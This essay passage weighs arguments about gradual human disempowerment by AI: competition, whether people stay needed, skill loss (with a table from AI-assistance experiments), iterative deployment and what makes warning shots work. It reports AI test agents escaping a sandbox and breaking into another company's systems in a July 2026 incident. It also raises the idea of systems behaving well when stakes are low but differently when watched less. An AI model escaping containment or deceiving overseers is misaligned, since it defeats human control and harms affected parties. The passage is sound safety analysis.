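Kasirzadeh's version does not need the fourth claim, because an alarming event does occur, but too late. Kasirzadeh also has to explain why the collapse would be permanent, since earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic did not come close to causing an irreversible collapse, and connections also let countries help one another. Hendrycks and colleagues treat gradual dependence as only one route to losing control. The others are a person deliberately releasing a dangerous agent and automated AI research advancing faster than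 its safeguards.

### Whether each step keeps paying

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive most of the change. A firm that supervises its AI closely spends time and wages on doing so, and may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Firms can copy AI systems cheaply, run them all night, and don't have to pay them a minimum wage. Expectations can also speed up the change. If students think software will soon do a job, fewer of them will train for it, and employers will then have more reason to use the software. The slippery-slope mechanisms, such as the falling cost of each further step, add to this pressure.

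However, companies that take careless steps often suffer commercially. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which argues that AI will spread slowly and remain under human control, as electricity and the internet did. In their example of self-driving cars, Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the market did not discipline social media companies in this way, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. In such cases they would rely on regulation, which ended similar races to cut safety costs in mining and steamboats.

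This is a good answer to worries about unreliable AI, but *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a danger that comes mainly from AI that works well. A firm that replaces its staff with reliable agents has no accidents to pay for, and a safety regulator has no reason to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces have some of the strongest reasons to keep up with their rivals.

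### Whether people need to be needed

For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to workers as pay, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and officials and soldiers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state run largely by AI to one that lives on oil revenue. Such a state doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes, so it has less reason to listen to them.

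But people can keep their influence when nobody needs their work. Pensioners vote, and most elected governments are careful about cutting pensions. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy. Defenders of the claim can answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on younger workers, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Neither example settles what would happen if a government needed almost none of its citizens. As Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has seen such a society, so their claim rests on analogies too.

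Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain necessary rather than be replaced, with more and more jobs consisting of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Coding agents provide some support for both views. Programmers still made most of the decisions about what to build, but Anthropic had a second AI model approve commands after finding that people did it poorly. If AI takes over much of the checking as well as the work, fewer of the new jobs will need people.

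Governments could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could shift the problem to politics, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state depended less on them. But nearly every voter would have a reason to defend the payments. Whether that would be enough depends on how much influence voters still had over what the government did.

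### Whether people can take the work back

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a future economy's dependence on AI to today's dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut down without causing enormous harm. They also expect people to lose the skills needed to take over from AI. Researchers have begun to test a small part of these predictions.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. Two of the researchers also ran the frozen-lake experiments. In the paper's first experiment, everyone worked through fifteen fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant that would give answers on request for the first twelve problems, then lost it without warning. The other group worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty. The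 table shows how both groups did on the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after AI help | Correct, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test with the AI's help. The second experiment excluded people based on a test everyone took beforehand without AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The reading experiment, which also began with an unaided question, found clear differences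 in both correct answers and skipping.

How people used the assistant may matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Those people solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the two kinds of user may have differed in other ways.

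Liu and colleagues suggest that an assistant that answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. People would then be judging effort against a rolling baseline. The effect could also reinforce itself, since each task a person hands over makes the next one feel more tiresome to do alone.

These experiments are only weak evidence for the claim about reversal. They lasted about fifteen minutes, and the researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows over years of use. Some people may simply have been annoyed to lose the assistant. They could also skip without penalty, whereas an accountant who gives up on the month's accounts may lose a client. The results are better evidence of how people respond in the first minutes of an AI outage than of whether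 a profession could relearn its work.

Some AI deployments are harder to reverse than others. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. Those models were new, so few customers can have built their work around them. But the Pentagon kept using Claude in Iran after an order to stop, because the model was already part of its systems. Going back is therefore possible, but probably easiest soon after a step, when people know least about its effects.

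### The case for small steps

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing successively more capable models instead of building a very powerful one in private and releasing it all at once. Early releases show how people use and misuse a model, and give governments, schools and companies time to respond while mistakes still do little harm.

Suppose a company's agent has a fault that appears in one session in 1,000 and costs $100 each time. A trial of 2,000 sessions has an 86% chance of revealing it, at an average cost of $200. If the company skips the trial and the agent runs ten million sessions before anyone fixes the fault, the cost is about $1 million. The same trial has only a 0.2% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in a million sessions, and it cannot reveal one that appears only when the agent has permissions it lacked in the trial.

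A company also has to discover an agent's faults faster than it widens the agent's permissions. If it widens them every month but takes three months to discover a typical fault, it may have widened them three more times before it learns what went wrong. It then has to act on what it has learned. The early shuttle flights exposed the O-ring problem without killing anyone, but NASA kept flying without fixing it.

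Narayanan and Kapoor think that people will usually have time to respond, because a better model changes little until companies build products on it and customers reorganise their work. Factories needed nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, since they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals have good reason to be cautious, since a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

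On this view, a system must do well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

The speed of change in coding agents counts against this. The working-hours figure is more than two years old, and in fourteen months Claude Code went from asking about nearly every change to asking about very few. Anthropic could do this quickly because it only had to change a setting in a product people already used. Good behaviour in minor tasks is also weak evidence if a system can recognise that the stakes are low and behave differently when they rise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that companies can test for with the help of AI.

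The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* does not treat slow adoption as enough to protect people. It warns that governments must invest heavily in resilience, meaning defences spread across society, or face more drastic measures later. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the same writers, adds that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as possible catastrophes. Kasirzadeh also wants bodies in many sectors to watch for harms that build up, so people who disagree about catastrophe can agree on some of the preparation.

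### What makes a warning work

People on both sides need a way to know when to stop. Many hope for a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event that falls short of catastrophe but prompts people to act. A warning shot only works if it comes early enough for people to respond, surprises them and makes a strong impression. They must also connect it with AI and want restraint as a result, and someone must have a workable policy ready.

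Gradual expansion is least likely to meet the condition of suddenness, which requires the event, or its visible effects, to happen over a short enough time for people to react together. Otherwise they may get used to each part before the next arrives. Armed robots are an example. Small drones began hunting individual soldiers in Ukraine, ground robots then joined the infantry, and in 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position with unmanned machines alone. None of these steps caused a worldwide outcry.

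A slow trend can still draw sudden attention if someone measures it and publishes the result. Ozone over Antarctica had been thinning for years when scientists reported the "hole" in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. But someone has to look for the trend, and AI companies may not be looking. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates sudden from gradual loss of control and notes that the companies' assessments typically deal with the sudden kind.

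### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents OpenAI was testing had escaped their closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" for itself and "for the world", according to The Indian Express. The incident meets most of the conditions, though some only in part.

| Condition | July 2026 incident |
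|---|---|
| Early enough to respond | Yes, people could still step in |
| Strong impression | Partly; it was alarming to read about, but most people felt no effect |
| Sudden | Mostly; the first news came all at once, but much of the alarm came weeks later |
| Surprising | Yes, even to some experts |
| Clearly connected with AI | Yes |
| Makes people want restraint | For some, while others wanted wider access to AI |
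| A policy is ready | Partly; Congress had bills to consider |

The later alarm followed a 91-page report by three outside researchers, whom OpenAI had allowed to investigate. Platformer points out that the company did not have to make so much detail public. If it had kept quiet, the same event would have been a much weaker warning.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower development in the weeks that followed. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, dismissed Amodei's proposal to pace development as unrealistic and suspected that its main aim was political control of AI. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and said that progress could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer". In Congress, one bill would require AI developers to publish safety cases, report critical incidents and undergo audits. Another would require them to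 be able to shut their systems down quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cautions that it may be too early to credit the incident for these bills, and the sponsors of the first had proposed versions of it before the incident.

The incident also gave some companies an argument for wider access to AI. Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself, because the government had made their developers limit the models' cybersecurity capabilities, so it turned to Chinese ones. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the industry alliance that formed in response as mostly a lobbying effort for open models.

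The causes of actual pauses are harder to identify. On 30 November, in a second essay on pacing AI development, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The 14-day wait dates from the same essay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, so the delay isn't good evidence that the warning worked.

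The incident partly changed Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The Indian Express reports that they now think companies have applied basic controls less well than the two had expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak controls. They do not think people are losing control, because the agents were still pursuing their assigned tasks and people could intervene.

The July incident shows that a dramatic failure can get attention and perhaps some action. It is less informative about the gradual changes that worry Kulveit and colleagues. The agents broke out of limits that OpenAI had set. When an office gives its agent one more permission, it changes the limits itself, so nobody has to break in anywhere and there may be nothing to report.

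### Observations that would favour each side

| Question | Favours the case for danger | Favours the case for small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Why do steps stop? | Only because no work is left to hand over | Because people judge that further steps cost too much |
| Who keeps influence? | People lose bargaining power and political influence where AI does most of the work | They keep both, even where few employers need them |
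| Can people go back? | Recovering from a shutdown takes longer every year | Staff can still do the essential work |
| How fast is adoption? | AI takes on high-stakes tasks before anyone has tested it on them | Permission follows a good record on similar tasks |
| Do warnings work? | People respond less to each new incident | Companies and governments act on slow trends before anyone is hurt |

Some figures that seem relevant, such as rising wages, would fit either view. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. These figures would show how much people had handed over to AI, but not whether they could take it back.

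A firm could test whether it can still manage without its AI agents by switching them off for one day a year and recording what share of its essential work staff complete. If the share fell from 90% to 60% over three years, going back would be getting harder, even if nothing had yet gone wrong. If it stayed near 90% while the agents did more and more of the ordinary work, the firm would have good evidence that it could still go back.
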